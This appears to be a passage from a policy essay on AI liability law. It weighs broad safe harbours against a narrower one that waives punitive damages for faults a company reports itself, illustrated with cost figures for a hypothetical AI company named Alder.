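The company may do no more than the standard requires. Once Alder has spent $10 million to qualify, it has no financial reason to spend another $5 million on a safeguard that would prevent $30 million of harm to other people. The victims of that harm also lose their right to compensation. If the standard requires only disclosure, a company can describe a danger accurately, leave it in place and be safe from lawsuits. A lab also has a strong reason to lobby for a low standard, or for a complete shield like the one OpenAI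 once backed in Illinois.

A narrower safe harbour could address companies' fear of testing and still let victims sue. Lawmakers could rule out punitive damages for a fault that a company found itself and promptly reported to a regulator. In the last example, Alder would then expect to pay $21 million if it tested the filter and reported the fault but didn't repair it, compared with $20 million if it never tested. It still wouldn't spend $150 million on the repair, but the regulator would know about the fault and could order Alder to fix it.
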